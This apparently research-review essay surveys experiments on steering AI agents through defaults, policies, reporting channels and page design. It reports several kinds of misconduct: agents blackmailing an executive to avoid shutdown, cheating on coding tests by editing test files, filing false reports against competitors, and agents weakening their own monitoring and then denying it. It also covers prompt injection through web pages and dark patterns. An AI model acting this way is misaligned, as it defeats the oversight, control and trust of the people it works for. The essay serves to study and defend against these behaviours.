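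Even the reversal depends on the wording of the neutral question. When Parikh asked "Should I go with Luna?", models of every generation agreed less once the user added "right?", with no clear trend over time. Models said yes to this neutral question 71% of the time, compared with 48% for "Is Luna the better choice?", so agreement had more room to fall. Net pull has a similar weakness, because it also subtracts a baseline that can change with the question's wording. Comparing two versions of the same sentence, such as "maybe?" and "right?", avoids the problem, and that comparison gave much the same result in old and new models.

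Much of this instability probably comes from post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that predicts text into an assistant. Parikh tested four open models at successive stages of training, and all four agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?" only after post-training. Owusu and colleagues found that the pathways behind anchoring also differ between models with and without post-training. Since companies revise their post-training with each release, a new version may respond differently to a default even if its knowledge has barely changed.

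Results from people may also become a poorer guide to how AI assistants respond to nudges. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models with people across a large collection of psychology experiments. Models without post-training became more like people with each generation, but the gap between them and the post-trained assistants grew. An overseer may therefore learn less about a new assistant from a nudge that works on people, or from one that worked on an older model because that model resembled people.

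Several earlier findings about language models did not hold up when researchers retested them. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined studies that had compared models' moral judgements with people's. Changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed the models' answers, and Oh and Demberg concluded that the earlier claims were untenable. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* notes that an early report of sycophancy in models without post-training did not replicate on OpenAI's models of that kind.

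Advice on how to write prompts also goes out of date. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) repeated a study of code generation with other model versions. Showing the model a few worked examples raised the share of tasks it solved from 47.5% to 51.7% in the original study, but only from 42.3% to 43.6% in the repeat, so about two thirds of the benefit had gone. Results from repeated runs of the same model usually differed by 2% or less, so a company could get consistent results from a prompt until it changed models.

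Retesting is at least cheap, at about a dollar per model for Parikh's test. He recommends using new phrasings for each release and keeping the rest of the design fixed, so that a model trained on the old phrasings isn't mistaken for one that has changed more generally. A company could likewise test several dozen wordings of each default whenever it changes models, and focus mainly on the one that works worst.

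## Can the environment steer agents away from harmful actions?

Agents in the shopping and game experiments have little reason to resist a nudge, so those experiments can't show whether the decision environment still matters when a harmful action would finish the task or keep the agent running. Researchers need to test agents in those situations.

### The blackmail scenario

Lynch and colleagues built the best-known test of this kind at Anthropic in 2025. The agent handles email for an invented company and learns from the messages that an executive who is having an affair is about to shut it down. The agent can accept the shutdown, object openly, or threaten to reveal the affair. Models from several developers often chose the threat.

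In an earlier study, also from 2025, Gomez used this scenario to test safeguards on ten models in 66,600 runs. The agents resorted to blackmail in 38.73% of runs without any safeguard, and in 1.21% when they had an escalation channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. Wiser Human reports a rate of 0.85% for the best combination it tried, and says the main findings held for all ten models.

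Few of the nudges in shops and games had an effect this large. But the channel added an option instead of only presenting the same ones differently. The agent blackmails to avoid being shut down. If reporting the problem brings a pause, the agent gets much of what it wanted without threatening anyone, which even an Econ would prefer. The result is encouraging because it shows that agents take a good alternative when they have one, but it is weak evidence about the effects of defaults or wording.

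A guaranteed pause also gives an agent a reason to file a report even when nothing is wrong, because the company has to honour the pause and the agent can use it to delay its own shutdown. Wiser Human worries that more capable agents might report selectively to discredit people who could later limit their autonomy. Gomez cites experiments by Ye and Steinhardt (2026) in which misaligned agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors. Nothing like this happened in Gomez's own coding study, where each agent worked alone and had no competitors.

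Another way to discourage blackmail is to tell the agent that someone may audit its actions. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a 2026 workshop paper, describes a test of three models in the same kind of scenario. The prompt stated the probability of an audit, from 0 to 95%. As the stated probability rose, harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points, and the models discussed the probability more in their written reasoning.

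Raising the chance of being caught is an incentive, since it makes the harmful act worth less. To test presentation, a researcher would hold the probability fixed and change only its description, for example by writing "one in twenty" in some runs and "5%" in others.

The study came closest to testing framing in prompts that named who would suffer from the agent's misconduct, such as engineers who would lose their jobs or other copies of the agent that the company would deactivate. The models generally acknowledged these consequences but didn't consistently change their behaviour. Drawing an agent's attention to a harm therefore doesn't reliably stop the agent from causing it, perhaps because the agent has already taken the harm into account.

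### Coding tasks with faulty tests

Gomez's 2026 study uses a more ordinary temptation than blackmail, which is cheating on programming tasks. The tasks come from *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark that adapts competitive programming problems so that an agent can easily cheat. Gomez chose nine problems with faulty tests. Most of the tests accept only one stored answer, although the problem allows several, and some of the stored answers are wrong.

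In one problem, any pair of numbers with a certain mathematical property is correct, but the checker accepts only one pair. One of its numbers is the date of the contest, apparently as a joke by the organisers, so no honest method would produce it. The agent can either submit a correct solution that fails the test or cheat. On nine other problems with sound tests, the agents hardly ever cheated, so the faulty tests do seem to tempt them to.

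Eight models from five developers attempted each problem five times under each of five conditions, for 45 runs per model and 360 runs in total per condition. In four of the conditions, agents had an escalation channel, a written policy against reward hacking, both, or neither. In the fifth, Gomez added only a four-sentence instruction to the prompt, telling the agent to avoid reward hacking and to leave the task unfinished if finishing it required reward hacking. The table gives the percentage of runs with reward hacking.

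| Model | Neither | Short instruction | Channel only | Policy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 11.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6 | 42.2 | 37.8 | 31.1 | 24.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 24.4 | 48.9 | 28.9 | 31.1 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 22.2 | 6.7 | 11.1 | 6.7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.6 | 0 | 17.8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 37.8 | 26.7 | 11.1 | 8.9 | 0 |
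| Kimi K2.7 Code | 8.9 | 4.4 | 6.7 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 23.6 | 16.9 | 15.0 | 9.7 | 5.3 |

Every model had its lowest hacking rate with both measures in place, though some had already reached zero with fewer measures. Six of the eight models didn't hack at all with both in place, and the two Gemini models accounted for all 19 remaining cases.

Gemini 3.5 Flash hacked more often with either measure alone than with neither, but the increases were two and three runs out of 45, which could easily be chance. The result for the short instruction is more worrying, because the number of runs with hacking doubled from 11 to 22. A company that tested those four sentences on most of the other models would have seen less hacking, and might then have increased it by using them with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

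The measures had no detectable effect on how many problems the agents solved, although the study could have missed a change of less than about 10 points. The agents solved 50.6% of problems with neither measure and 52.5% with both. Using both measures didn't noticeably raise the cost of a run. The policy alone raised it by about 14% and the short instruction alone by 11%, perhaps because the agents spent longer looking for a way out of the conflict.

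Some of what the study counts as hacking is fairly mild, because any change to a test file counts, even if the agent also solves the problem. Across the four main conditions, agents changed test files in 95 runs, and in 70 of those, independent checks confirmed that their solution was correct. The agents exceeded their authority, but one could see this as an unauthorised repair. Without those 70 runs, the hacking rates are 15.3% with neither measure, 10.6% with the channel, 4.7% with the policy and 3.6% with both. The overall reduction is about as large as before, but the channel now adds very little to the policy.

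### How much of this is choice architecture?

The channel adds an option and the policy is an instruction, so neither is a pure nudge. On its own, the policy reduced hacking by about 14 percentage points, compared with 9 for the channel. The text introducing the channel also contained instructions, and the prompt for agents with both measures included the stronger wording "must escalate rather than proceed". Gomez acknowledges that this wording may explain some of the combined effect.

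Gomez describes the two measures as reinforcing each other because agents used the channel more often with the policy (26.4% of runs) than without it (16.4%). But the hacking rates show no such reinforcement. Gomez estimates that the channel alone reduces the odds of hacking by a factor of 2.14 and the policy alone by a factor of 4.10. If their effects were independent, the two together would reduce the odds by a factor of about 8.8 (2.14 × 4.10). The estimate for the combination is close to that, at 9.2, with a range of 5.0 to 16.8.

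Agents filed 154 reports, and in 152 of those runs they didn't hack. Gomez takes this as evidence that the reporting channel redirects agents from hacking to reporting. But most runs involved no hacking even without a channel, and the reports may have come from agents that were already being careful. When Gomez added the channel alone, hacking fell by 31 runs and agents filed 59 reports, so at most about half of the reports replaced a hack. When Gomez added it to the policy, hacking fell by 16 runs and agents filed 95 reports, so at most about one in six did. These figures are rough because runs vary by chance, but they suggest that most reports came from agents that wouldn't have hacked anyway.

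The results for individual models show the same pattern. Kimi never hacked when it had both measures, but it used the channel in only 2 of 45 runs, and the policy alone had already reduced its hacking rate to zero. Gemini 3.5 Flash didn't use the channel at all in that condition. Gemini 3.1 Pro filed reports in more than half of its runs, more than any other model, and still hacked in a quarter of them.

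The reports are useful even when they don't prevent a hack. Of the 154 reports, 153 correctly identified the fault. In the conditions with a reporting channel, another model found the fault in 38% of runs when it read the agents' visible reasoning and code comments, and in 48% when it also read their reports. On the problem with the contest date, Claude Fable 5 reported that the checker compared text when it should have tested a mathematical property. It had confirmed by calculation that its own answers and the stored ones were valid, and it described a checker that would accept either. A company could use such a report to repair the test, which would remove that incentive to hack for later agents.

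The comparison between the short instruction and the policy comes closest to testing the effect of presentation. Both define reward hacking in the same words and direct the agent to leave the task unfinished if there is a conflict, but the rate was 16.9% with the instruction and 9.7% with the policy. The policy is a separate, named document, which may have given it more authority. It also lists the prohibited actions in detail, so the two differ in information as well as presentation.

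A proper test would give every agent the same policy and the same reporting channel, described neutrally, and change only how they appear. The reporting tool could come first or last in the list of tools. The form for finishing a task could have "report a problem" already selected in some runs and "submit solution" in others. The description could state that nine in ten reports lead to a repair, or that one in ten doesn't. If any of these changes reduced hacking, that would be evidence that choice architecture can restrain an agent that stands to gain from misbehaving. Neither of Gomez's studies makes this comparison.

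### Wording and a way to stop

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* by taking existing programming tasks and altering the tests to contradict the written specification. They told the agents to follow the specification, so any run that passed the tests must have involved cheating.

On a set of short, single-file problems, the wording of the prompt greatly affected how often agents cheated. Two loose prompts told the agent to implement the function and not to change the tests, and GPT-5 and o3 each cheated more than 85% of the time with both. The strictest prompt told the agent to examine the tests critically, and to stop and explain if it found one that was wrong. It reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated in 33% of runs. The choice of prompt did not significantly affect performance on the original, solvable problems.

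The effect was much smaller on larger tasks that resemble real software work. GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time with the strict prompt and 66% with a looser one. For Claude Opus 4.1, the rates were 50% and 55%. An overseer who tested the strict prompt only on the short problems would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5 had almost stopped cheating. The earlier experiments on defaults showed that the effect of wording depends on the model and the game. Here, the effect of even an explicit instruction depends on the size of the task.

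Giving the agent a way to stop was more effective. On the larger tasks, Zhong and colleagues normally let the agent submit up to ten times, with feedback on which tests had failed. When they also let it end the run at once by asking for a human to step in, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but the effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much weaker.

In this experiment, the exit had a larger effect than strict wording had on the same tasks, whereas in Gomez's study the policy had a larger effect than the channel. This may be because the tasks in this experiment have no honest solution, so an agent without an exit had to keep submitting work it knew would fail. Gomez's agents could solve the problem correctly, even if the checker then rejected their answer. An exit may therefore matter most when every other way of ending the task is a failure. The studies also used different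 models, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

Zhong and colleagues also tested hard limits on agents' access to the tests. Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them preserved most of the honest performance and removed one form of cheating, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1. These limits don't depend on how a model responds to the wording of a prompt, so a company that can impose one without losing much useful work has little reason to rely on wording instead.

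### What a rate of zero means

Six models in Gomez's study reached a hacking rate of zero with both measures in place, but each had only 45 such runs. A model with a true rate of about 6.4% would still have a 5% chance of 45 clean runs in a row, so at 95% confidence the data are compatible with any true rate up to that level. At a rate of 6.4%, an agent that met twenty tasks of this kind would have about a 73% chance of hacking at least once.

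The calculation treats the runs as independent, but they are five attempts at each of nine problems. Without any safeguard, the rate ranged from 2.5% on one problem to 77.5% on another. If a model tends to behave the same way each time it attempts a problem, five attempts at one problem provide less information than one attempt at each of five problems.

Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per problem and ρ measures how alike those attempts are, from 0 to 1. Gomez estimates ρ at 0.31 from the runs without safeguards. With five attempts per problem, the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.31, or 2.24, so 45 runs count as about 20 independent ones.

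| If the five attempts at a problem are | Equivalent independent runs | Highest rate compatible with zero hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 45 | 6.4% |
| As alike as the runs without safeguards | about 20 | 14% |
| Always the same | 9 | 28% |

The middle row is only a rough guide, because the estimate of 0.31 comes from all eight models together and may not apply to any one of them. Pooling the six models with no hacks would give 270 clean runs and a much lower limit, but that limit would also be unreliable, because the models were grouped by their results and all faced the same nine problems.

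A company would need about 3,000 runs without hacking, ideally on 3,000 different faulty tasks, to show with 95% confidence that an agent hacks in fewer than one in a thousand such tasks. The benchmark had only nine suitable problems, and Gomez used all of them. The evidence that the combined measures reduce hacking is much stronger than the evidence that they eliminate it. Even in a cautious analysis that allows for the repeated problems, the measures reduced the odds of hacking by a factor of about 5.6, with a range of 2.1 to 14.6.

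The choice of models also affects the size of the reduction. Gomez screened 14 models and excluded the six that hacked in fewer than 8% of runs without safeguards. This makes sense for an experiment, since a model that never hacks can't improve. But across all 14 models, the average hacking rate without safeguards would be about 15% instead of 23.6%, so a typical model has less room to improve.

The screening also makes the starting rates slightly too high. The screening and baseline figures are identical, so the same runs seem to have been used for both. Kimi had four hacks in 45 runs, the minimum to qualify, so it may have qualified partly by chance, and a repeat without safeguards might have shown a lower rate. This matters little for models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, which were far above the threshold.

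### When an agent suspects a test

A model that recognises an experiment may behave better than it would in real use. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* provides some evidence of this from a condition in which the models were told outright that the scenario was a behavioural evaluation. This hardly changed the behaviour of Claude Opus 4 and partly reduced the harmful behaviour of DeepSeek's R1. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved about as well as it did when the prompt stated a high chance of an audit.

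Telling a model that it is being tested is different from the model suspecting it, and three models are too few to represent all the others. Still, for a model like Sonnet 4, a good result in a scenario that looks artificial may be weak evidence of what it would do in a real company. The blackmail scenario is especially prone to this problem because its code is public and many people have written about it, so newer models may have been trained on it.

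Suspicion could also distort the comparison between conditions. A prompt that contains a policy against cheating and a tool for reporting faults may seem more like a test of honesty than a prompt with neither. Some of the improvement that Gomez found could come from agents that believed someone was watching. The same belief might improve behavior in a real workplace, but only until agents learned that nobody read the reports. To check whether suspicion explains some of the improvement, a researcher could compare how often models mention being tested in each condition, and give some agents a policy on an unrelated subject.

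### When nobody in a team is responsible

Companies increasingly let several agents work on a task together, which changes each agent's decision environment. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model, each made up of a manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

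The teams usually gave less weight to safety. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1.

Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents responsible for one part of the program seldom tested the whole. In the ordinary teams, at least one agent noticed the harm to patients in only about 27% of runs on average. Agents that did notice it were more likely than single agents to ignore it, excuse it or call it someone else's job.

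Requiring programmers to report safety concerns to the manager didn't close the gap, and neither did having the agents review one another's work. This qualifies Gomez's argument that more capable agents will have more to report, because how much an agent notices also depends on its role. The most capable model here had the widest gap, since an agent that never looks at the whole system has nothing to report.

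Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better. Averaged over the five models, it raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points over an ordinary team, roughly to the level of a single agent. A safety document written by the manager raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32. The safety lead worked mainly by getting agents to test the program and fix what they found. The document had almost no effect on testing but seems to have made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the work.

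The results were weaker in a second task, where a news recommender had to balance popularity against misinformation. The safety lead alone made almost no difference on average, and the combination closed only about two thirds of the gap. All the models were versions of Claude. Like Gomez's policy, both measures rely on instructions. The results show that an instruction's effect depends on which agent receives it and how much authority comes with it. These are features of the environment that a list of tools or a default doesn't capture.

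### What happened at OpenAI

These problems have also appeared outside planned experiments, in two incidents at OpenAI. The first is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The evaluation that led to it included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved. According to figures that Gomez quotes from OpenAI's report, these made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of what the agents discussed with one another.

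The agents continued their intrusion for days after they had found the correct answer. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Gomez suggests that if they had reported this belief, a human could have corrected it. That seems right for an agent willing to report, and a reporting channel would have been easy to provide. But OpenAI also found that training had rewarded the model behind the incident for probing beyond its boundaries, and that the model probed more as training went on. A model with that habit may keep probing even if it is later given a reporting tool. OpenAI therefore also proposes changing the training to reward agents that recognise a broken task and stop safely.

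The second case became public in October 2026. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI's agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring, and one of them later denied doing so. The agents had taken routine instructions as permission. OpenAI thought the cause might be only excessive persistence, but had no explanation it found satisfactory. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that the incidents happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI didn't rank them among its most serious.

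No one had set out to steer these agents towards the monitoring system, but they concluded from ordinary instructions, written for another purpose, that they could change it. A policy like Gomez's might have helped if it had mentioned monitoring, but its author would have had to foresee the problem. The company could instead deny agents permission to change the system that monitors them. How they interpret their instructions would then matter much less.

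## Who else can steer the agent

Anyone who controls a page can steer an agent that keeps whatever the page preselects. On a company's internal systems that may be the overseer, but on the open web it is usually a seller, publisher or advertiser.

*Visual Authority Drift* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an agent's choice of permissions depends on who sets the default. The agents in the study had to choose a permission to finish a task. If a task requires one photo, for example, the agent can share only that photo, open the whole library, or refuse access. In some runs the page preselected the narrowest permission that was enough for the task, and in others a broader one. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent granted exactly what the task required.

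| Model | Nothing highlighted or preselected | Narrow permission preselected | Broad permission preselected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 82 | 96 | 38 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72 | 100 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 88 | 100 | 46 |

Every model benefited when the page preselected the narrow permission, but the harm from preselecting the broad one was far larger. A user could easily miss that harm, because agents that met the broad default still completed 92% to 100% of their tasks. The narrow default also reduced Qwen2.5-VL's task completion to 64%, from 96% on the neutral page.

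### Pages written for machines

It is possible to influence an agent without deceiving it. Mecha-nudges influence agents without making a page materially worse for people. Frey and Ethayarajh looked for them in product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. They measured how much a listing helps a model predict whether an agent will choose the product.

They first had GPT-5-mini, as a stand-in for ChatGPT, read each listing and decide whether to select it. They balanced the sample so that half of the decisions went each way. Then they trained two copies of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict those decisions, one given the listing and the other given no input. They tested both copies on new listings and compared how much probability each assigned to GPT-5-mini's actual decision.

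The copy that is given nothing can do no better than 50%. If the other copy gives the actual decision a probability of 80%, the listing supplies log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits, of usable information. The maximum is 1 bit, when the model is certain and right. A listing that misleads the model has a negative score. For example, a probability of 30% gives about −0.74 bits.

The data cover about 1.06 million listings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 5 million from after it. The average was 0.645 bits for the older listings and 0.143 bits higher for the newer ones. The maximum is 1 bit, so the average rose by 40% of the 0.355 bits possible. This is roughly like raising the probability assigned to the actual decision from 78% to 86%.

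Listings did not become noticeably more or less informative to people. In a survey about listings from both periods, the newer ones contained an estimated 0.015 fewer bits of information that people could use, a difference small enough to be chance. AI-written text doesn't seem to explain the rise either. When Frey and Ethayarajh had GPT-5-mini rewrite old listings, the measure rose by only 0.019 bits. It didn't rise at all in descriptions of medicines, which follow fixed templates.

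These data can't show that sellers meant to influence agents. Some may have copied successful competitors, and Frey and Ethayarajh define a mecha-nudge by its effect, so a seller can create one by accident. The timing only partly supports deliberate adaptation. The measure rose again after October 2024, when ChatGPT gained a search feature that could read live listings, as one would expect if sellers were writing for agents. But it had first jumped within months of ChatGPT's release, when ChatGPT couldn't yet read live listings. Frey and Ethayarajh suggest that sellers may have tried to appeal to ChatGPT then and given up when they saw no results. The two groups of listings may also differ in other ways, because the older group includes only listings still on the site in November 2025.

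The measure rises when a decision becomes easier to predict, whether the agent buys or rejects, so a rise also doesn't show that agents became more likely to buy. Words such as "junk" raise it by making rejection more predictable. There is some sign of a commercial benefit. Among newer listings that the agent would select, each additional bit was associated with 15.5% more customer reviews, a rough proxy for sales, after adjusting for the seller and the listing's age. But this is a correlation, and better sellers may write clearer listings.

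### Designs that trick agents

Dark patterns are a more direct threat, because they are meant to work against the user. Cuvin and colleagues found that these designs worked on the web agents they tested about twice as often as on people. They also compared six kinds of dark pattern. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which each kind worked, with the range across six agents.

| Kind of design | Example | Agents | People |
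|---|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | a subscription that is hard to cancel | 86–100 | 44 |
| Social proof | a claim that many others are buying | 60–94 | 18 |
| Urgency | a countdown timer | 50–88 | 23 |
| Sneaking | an extra item already in the basket | 50–86 | 55 |
| Misdirection | a question with a double negative | 47–66 | 23 |
| Forced action | an unnecessary account registration | 46–72 | 34 |

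People did worst on sneaking, where the best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3, did slightly better than they did. The gap between people and agents was widest for social proof. Cuvin and colleagues generated most of these pages with a process that made the tricks harder to avoid, so the rates could overstate the danger of an ordinary website. But on 100 pages copied from real sites, the tricks worked on agents 55% to 71% of the time, compared with 33% for people.

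More reasoning can make an agent easier to steer. In one example, a user wanted the best air fryer, and a pop-up urged shoppers to secure a particular one before it was gone forever. With a small reasoning allowance, Gemini 2.5 Flash dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought a different air fryer. With a large allowance, it also closed the pop-up, but later recalled it as a possible sign that the product was worthwhile and bought the promoted one.

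Across all tasks, raising that allowance from 256 to 16,384 tokens increased the tricks' success rate from 38% to 71%. Part of this increase probably came from the agent getting better at completing tasks. With 256 tokens, it completed only 16% of its tasks, so in at least 46% of runs it neither finished nor fell for the trick. An agent that gets lost early may never reach the page with the hidden charge.

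In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested six web agents on four purpose-built sites and found that a single dark pattern worked 41% of the time on average. The rate was 72% for Skyvern and 69% for BrowserUse, two of the most capable agents, but only 12% for Agent-E. The less capable agents often escaped a trick because they got stuck or gave up before it could take effect. The rate also varied by model, averaging 66% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 54% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 51% with GPT-4o across three of the agents.

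Findings on popularity claims conflict. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, all six agents avoided the designs based on social proof, scarcity and urgency. But they seldom mentioned manipulation in their written reasoning, and they often just took the first or cheapest product, which happened not to be the promoted one. A different layout could therefore have produced the opposite result.

*Nudging Our Future*, an undergraduate thesis (Shulman, 2025), reports a more controlled test, in which OpenAI's web agent, Operator, bought one of four pencils with random prices and ratings. A "Buy Now" button nearly tripled the odds that Operator would choose a pencil, and a popularity claim more than doubled them. A scarcity warning had no clear effect, but when two pencils tied for the best price and rating, Operator bought the one with the cue in 16 of 20 runs for each of the three cues. So a cue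 with no clear effect in one test may still decide a close choice.

A person watching the agent can catch some of these tricks. In the second part of *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, 22 people did some tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing others. When supervising, 80% avoided the pre-ticked data-sharing box, compared with a third when working alone. They often avoided it because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they noticed fewer of the manipulations when supervising, since they mostly focused on the same things as the agent. They also let an unnecessary account registration go through more often (75% of the time, compared with 60% alone), though the groups were small, so this difference could be chance.

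Like web design, persuasion techniques such as appeals to authority influence current models, making them more likely to comply with improper requests.

### Decoys

A seller can also influence an agent by adding a product that nobody is meant to buy. Suppose a booking site lists one hotel at $100 a night with a rating of 4.0 and another at $150 with a rating of 4.6. It then adds a third at $160 with a rating of 4.5. The third hotel is more expensive and has a lower rating than the second, but it has a higher rating than the first. This decoy can make people more likely to choose the second hotel. Psychologists call this the decoy effect or attraction effect, and *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) traces it to work by Huber and others in 1982.

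The effect conflicts with a basic principle of rational choice, because the shopper learns nothing new about the first two hotels from the decoy. According to Halimeh and colleagues, a study by Bösch found that decoys systematically influence which products web agents choose. A seller could therefore steer an agent toward a product without changing that product's description.

Decoys may not work on every kind of model. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested Jev, the decision model that kept nearly every default in the grocery shop. Jev had to choose the right label for a piece of text, with two labels to choose from and then with a third added. When the third label resembled one of the original two, it took probability away from that one, which is the opposite of the decoy effect. The added label changed Jev's top choice in 5% to 6% of all cases, and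 in 14% to 16% of those where the original choice was close.

These labels were similar to the originals but not plainly worse, so they weren't strictly decoys. Still, the result suggests that if an overseer adds a second, inferior safe tool to make the first look better, a model like Jev might choose the first less often.

### Whose cues should count

Training agents to ignore cues would protect users from sellers' nudges, but it could also make the overseer's nudges less effective. Consistency training similarly reduced the effect of helpful cues along with misleading ones.

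One reply is that agents should weigh a cue by its source. Developers already train models to do something similar with instructions. In the hierarchy that *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes, the system prompt has the highest authority, followed by the user, the earlier conversation and the output of tools, which includes web pages. If a web page tells the agent to forward a confidential file and the system prompt forbids this, the agent should obey the system prompt. An agent trained this way might follow an operator's default and disregard a seller's.

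This ranking settles conflicts between instructions, but a nudge seldom contains an instruction. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states the usual rule that a model follows the higher-level instruction if two conflict and follows both if they are compatible. A "best seller" badge doesn't conflict with a request to buy good coffee, so the rule gives the agent no reason to discount the badge. *IH-Challenge*, a dataset for training models to follow instruction hierarchies, includes a message disguised as a high-priority system instruction to reveal a secret PIN. A model could learn to reject every message of that kind and still buy whichever coffee has the badge.

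To resist nudges, an agent would have to rank sources of information as well as sources of commands. That would require finer distinctions, since a single web page can contain a seller's claim, an independent review and the user's own saved settings. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that models learn fewer than five fixed levels of authority, and that it is unclear if they can handle more.

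The permission test gives some evidence of what happens when an operator's instructions conflict with a page's design. The next table again gives the percentage of runs with the correct permission, but only for pages that preselected the broad one. In one condition, Wang and colleagues told the agent to grant only the minimum. In another, they had it work out what the task needed and check its choice against that.

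| Model | No safeguard | Instruction to grant the minimum | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 38 | 74 | 52 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12 | 20 | 38 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 46 | 66 | 100 |

The instruction helped every model, but even GPT-6 Luna granted the wrong permission in a third of runs. Warnings about dark patterns have had similarly limited effects. Cuvin and colleagues gave agents definitions and examples of the tricks and told the agents to avoid them, which lowered the tricks' success rate against GPT-4o from 79% to 60%. Ersoy and colleagues told agents exactly which trick to expect and how to avoid it, but the tricks still worked 43% of the time in the two scenarios tested.

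The self-check result is more encouraging. When GPT-6 Luna checked its choice, it picked the correct permission in every run where the page preselected the broad one and in 96% of runs where the page preselected the narrow one, so it chose well no matter who had set the default. But the task determined the correct permission, and the agent gained nothing from a broader one. An agent might check its choice and still keep a harmful shortcut if it helped finish the work.

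Even if weighing cues by source worked perfectly, the agent would be keeping the overseer's default because the operator set it. That makes the default an instruction, something like "use this tool unless you have a good reason not to". The overseer could write that sentence instead and test whether the agent obeys it. A default on a company's internal web form might not count as the operator's, because it reaches the agent through a tool, like any other page. To give it more authority than a seller's default, the overseer would have to state it in the system prompt.

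### Does resistance carry over?

An agent that has learned to resist one trick may still fall for another. In *Don't Click That*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to check each click an agent proposes. This checker classifies the click as legitimate, useless or deceptive. During training, the penalty for approving a deceptive click was ten times the penalty for rejecting a legitimate one. Another model then turned the checker's remaining mistakes into written advice, which the checker reads before classifying a click.

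Zhang and colleagues report that their method reduced susceptibility by 53.8%. The clearest gain was for an agent running on UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which fell for a trick in 23.5% of tasks without the checker and 1.5% with it. With the checker, the agent also completed 58% of its tasks, up from 43.5%. A smaller checker stopped every trick, but the agent then completed only 35.5% of its tasks, presumably because the checker rejected too many good clicks.

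The benefit carried over only modestly to a different model. When Zhang and colleagues gave the written advice to a commercial model without training it, the tricks worked 19.4% of the time instead of 25%. The main tests used new pages but the same kinds of tricks as in training, so they don't show how the checker would handle unfamiliar ones.

A model may resist one cue but still follow a similar one. Consistency training protected models much less against cues in a new position, and newer assistants resist "right?" but are still swayed by "maybe?". Sellers can change their wording much faster than developers can retrain a model.

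Another approach is to change what the agent encounters, so that it doesn't have to resist. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) describes a defence called Veer, which alters a page's state before the agent acts. In one set of tests, each with a single dark pattern, agents using Veer avoided the trick completely in 20 of 22 categories. The advantage held across several agents and models.

Wang and colleagues instead separate the options from their presentation. The agent copies the available permissions into plain text, and a second model judges the choice using only that text and the user's request. If the two disagree, both reconsider, and then the second model decides. On pages that both highlighted and preselected the broad permission, this raised the rate of correct choices from 12–40% to 96–100%. Because the second model never sees the page, the method doesn't need to recognise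 particular visual tricks, but it also discards an overseer's highlighting and preselection along with a seller's. Any preference the overseer has must therefore be in the text.

The method was much less reliable when a task required two permissions. With broad permissions preselected, GPT-6 Luna got both right and finished the task in every run, but Qwen3.5-9B never did. It had also failed every two-permission task on the neutral page without the second model's help, so the page's design was not the only reason it failed.
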